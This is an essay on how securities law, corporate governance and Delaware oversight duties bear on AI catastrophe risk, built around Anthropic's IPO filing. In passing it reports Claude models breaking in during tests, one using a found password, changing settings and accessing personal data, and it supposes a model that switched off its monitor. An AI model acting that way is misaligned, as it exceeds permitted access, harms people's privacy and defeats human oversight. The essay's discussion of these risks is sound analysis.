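A risk factor informs investors and protects the company from the claim that it hid something. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement was false or left out something important. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. If Anthropic had omitted the warning about catastrophe and an AI disaster then cut the share price from $83 to $50, a buyer might recover $33 a share. Because Anthropic included the warning, the buyer would probably recover nothing on that ground.

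Someone who was injured by the disaster but owned no shares can recover nothing under Section 11 in either case. The warning also doesn't oblige Anthropic to reduce the risk. A company could predict human extinction in its prospectus and take no precautions without being liable under Section 11, provided it didn't claim to have taken any.

Investors could respond to the warning by paying less for shares, which would make it more expensive for a dangerous company to raise money. But the risk of extinction gives them no reason to prefer other shares, since those would be worthless too. In a smaller disaster, limited liability caps shareholders' losses at what they paid. The offering price suggests that the warning worried few investors.

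Disclosure did produce some useful evidence. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent, because the company had described a security problem as a mere possibility after it had already found one. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to report real incidents as well as hypothetical ones. The filing mentions the four break-ins by Claude models during tests, and Mills reports that in one of them the model used a password it had found, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. A prospectus is public, unlike the incident reports that California receives under SB 53 and keeps confidential.

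The filing is much less helpful on how likely a catastrophe is. Nolan notes that chief executive Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The phrase "could pose" is consistent with that estimate, but also with a chance of one in a million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company.

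Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that AI needs a second prospectus about the risks to everyone other than investors. The idea is attractive, but somebody would need a right to sue if the second prospectus were false. Investors can sue over a false first prospectus because they relied on it when they paid for shares.

### Who controls Anthropic

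Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate ownership from control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The founders act through a separate company, the Founder LLC. Lichtenberg (2026) sets out most of the terms in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

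| Holder | Power | When it ends or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, one Class T share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No end date, but Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| Founder LLC, one Class F share | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the other directors | Ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days |
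| Public and other Class A shareholders | The remaining 49.9% | Their votes also decide how the founders' share votes if most founders cannot agree |
| Employees, Class E shares | Votes on a few specified matters | Set by the company's charter |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google, Class N shares | No vote unless the law requires one | Shares generally become Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

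The trust's power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a planned release was reckless, they could advise against it or replace the directors they had chosen. The new directors would then have to overrule the chief executive, and the release could happen before they did.

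Vacancies weaken the trust further. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board on 7 October, before the offering. The trust was entitled to four of the seven seats but had filled only three, so its directors made up half of the six-member board, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Four of the five trustee seats are filled, by a health-charity executive, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees could probably recognise a badly run company, but to judge a disputed test for deception they would need advice from specialists, preferably including some who did not report to the managers asking to release the model.

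The rules for changing the trust are hard to check. According to loops, the charter in force before the offering gave shareholders no way to override the trust, and converting the trust's special share required its consent. But the agreement that governs the trust was not public, and loops presumed that it let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. The trust's power may therefore not be permanent, even though it has no end date.

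The founders' share has a clearer purpose. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic's description of the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The votes would protect founders who disagreed with investors, whether the founders wanted to hold back a profitable model or release a dangerous one.

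### Pressure that votes cannot stop

Creditors and suppliers can put pressure on a company without having votes. Mills puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, so the higher figure equals about 12 years of revenue at that rate. Mills reports that some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that if Anthropic missed certain obligations, it could default on others and lose access to its computers.

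Anthropic can still afford a short delay. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand before the offering, which added more than $90 billion. Together those sums cover more than a quarter of the commitments. A three-month delay would hurt, but one of several years could leave the company paying for computers it could not use profitably.

Anthropic acknowledges the conflict in its filing. It says that its success depends largely on building the best frontier models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone, and that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI because it expects to lose to rivals otherwise. This is consistent with Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy, which made its promises to delay a model depend on competitors.

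OpenAI gave safety as a reason for staying private a little longer. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes Altman as saying in September that the company had a lot to do first, including "what is going to be required for safety and alignment". Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reports that markets did not cause the delay. The safety explanation is plausible because OpenAI had paused some training the month before, but outsiders cannot verify it. Waiting also lets OpenAI put off publishing its own risk factors, in which it would have to describe its security failures under threat of investor lawsuits.

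### The duty of oversight

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law requires directors to supervise the company as well as vote on managers' proposals. The modern duty to supervise comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case brought by shareholders of a health-care company. The company had paid about $250 million, including fines, after prosecutors accused it of rewarding doctors for sending it patients, and the shareholders argued that the directors should have noticed.

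Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement of the case and explained that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to the board. Later decisions added that directors may not consciously ignore that information. They are not liable merely because the system fails. Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and for two decades courts dismissed most such claims early.

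*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a claim against directors for failing in their oversight could survive dismissal. Three people died after eating ice cream contaminated with listeria from Blue Bell Creameries in Texas. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and did not regularly schedule time to discuss the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was among the most important issues for a company that made only ice cream. The case settled for $60 million. In 2021, a Delaware court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over two crashes that killed 346 people.

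An AI developer's board that never discussed dangerous capabilities would look a lot like Blue Bell's. A claim against the directors would be harder to win if the board had discussed them and accepted the risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market, because the duty of oversight does not make directors liable for misjudging a business risk. Courts apply that duty more readily when a company breaks the law. SB 53 may therefore matter to directors beyond its $1 million fine, because it requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework. Directors who knowingly ignored violations would be ignoring illegal conduct.

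Suppose the safety team at the hypothetical developer whose model switched off its monitor reports the episode to the board on 5 February 2027. The directors ask questions, hear that engineers have changed the password, and approve the release on 1 March. The minutes would probably defeat a claim even if the model later caused a disaster. The claim would be much stronger if the report had stayed in a manager's inbox because the board had no way to receive it. The duty protects directors who hear and consider warnings, but leaves them to decide how much risk to accept. Board committees of the kind the White House accord calls for would help directors meet this duty.

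Only shareholders can normally bring such a claim, and they bring it on the company's behalf. They first have to show that asking the board to sue would be pointless, usually because too many of the directors would have to sue themselves. Any damages go to the company. In the Boeing case, the directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement to Boeing, so the families of the dead had to bring separate suits for their own losses.

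### What public benefit status changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives cautious directors more protection. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled that Craigslist's controlling directors could not run an ordinary company for public benefit while openly rejecting the aim of making money for shareholders. Directors of an ordinary company can still delay a product, but they are safer if they explain that an accident would hurt the business in the long run. Anthropic's directors can say openly that they are giving up profit to protect strangers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines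 to watch* (2026) suggested that this might lead some investors to value the shares less.

Those strangers cannot enforce the balance, however, because under Delaware's statute directors owe no duty to members of the public based on their interest in the company's public benefit. A shareholder of a listed company can sue if she owns at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, about 24,100 Anthropic shares would be enough. A pension fund or a rich critic could easily afford that, but winning would be difficult. If the directors were informed and had no personal interest in the decision, the court would ask only whether any person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it.

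Since 2020, Delaware has also let a company give up its public benefit status with the approval of its board and a simple majority of shareholder votes, unless its charter requires more. The founders alone hold a simple majority of votes on most questions, so the directors chosen by the trust could be an important obstacle to that change.

### Who would want to delay a profitable model?

Suppose a developer worth $1.4 trillion has a model ready to sell. Waiting three months for more safety work would cost it $10 billion and lower the chance of a disaster by 0.3 percentage points. The disaster would make its shares worthless and cut the value of all other companies by 5%. These numbers are illustrative. A shareholder gains financially from the delay if

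reduction in the chance of disaster × what she would lose in one > her share of the cost of waiting

One investor is an employee whose only investment is $100,000 in the developer's shares. Another holds an index fund with $1,400 in the developer and $100,000 in other companies.

| Shareholder | Cost of waiting | Expected loss avoided | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $714 | $300 | Loses $414 |
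| Index investor | $10 | $19 | Gains $9 |

The index investor is better off if waiting lowers the chance of disaster by more than about 0.16 percentage points, while the employee needs a reduction of more than 0.71 points. The thresholds differ because a disaster would damage almost everything the index investor owns, whereas the employee can lose only one company's shares. If some of the developer's customers went to listed rivals during the delay, the index investor would also get part of the $10 back. But her fund probably owns chipmakers and data-centre companies that would suffer if many developers slowed down.

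Anthropic's founders face the same choice as the employee, with much more money at stake. Each holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. In this example, waiting would leave each founder about $83 million worse off. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce each founder's own loss to about $17 million. Someone with $4 billion left might willingly accept that loss to make a catastrophe less likely, especially if they expected the catastrophe to harm them too.

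Employees may also care about more than their shares. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that frontier laboratories were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). But employees and founders can both have a great deal of money in Anthropic's shares, and if Mowshowitz is right about the trust, together they could overrule the one body in the structure that is supposed to have no financial interest.

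The law gives index investors little help. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that directors should consider how Meta's pursuit of profit harmed the rest of his portfolio. The Delaware court dismissed the case, holding that directors of an ordinary company owe their duty to shareholders as owners of that company, not as owners of the whole market. Anthropic's directors may consider wider harm because the company is a public benefit corporation, but index investors cannot make them give that harm a particular weight.

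She would also find it difficult to vote for the delay, because shareholders elect directors and approve major changes but do not vote on model releases. Large funds have occasionally used board elections to change a company's course. In 2021 the small investment firm Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with support from the biggest index fund managers, after arguing that the company was badly prepared for a shift away from oil. A similar campaign could work at Microsoft or Amazon, where no founder holds a majority of the votes, but Anthropic's founders could vote it down, as could Meta's and Alphabet's.
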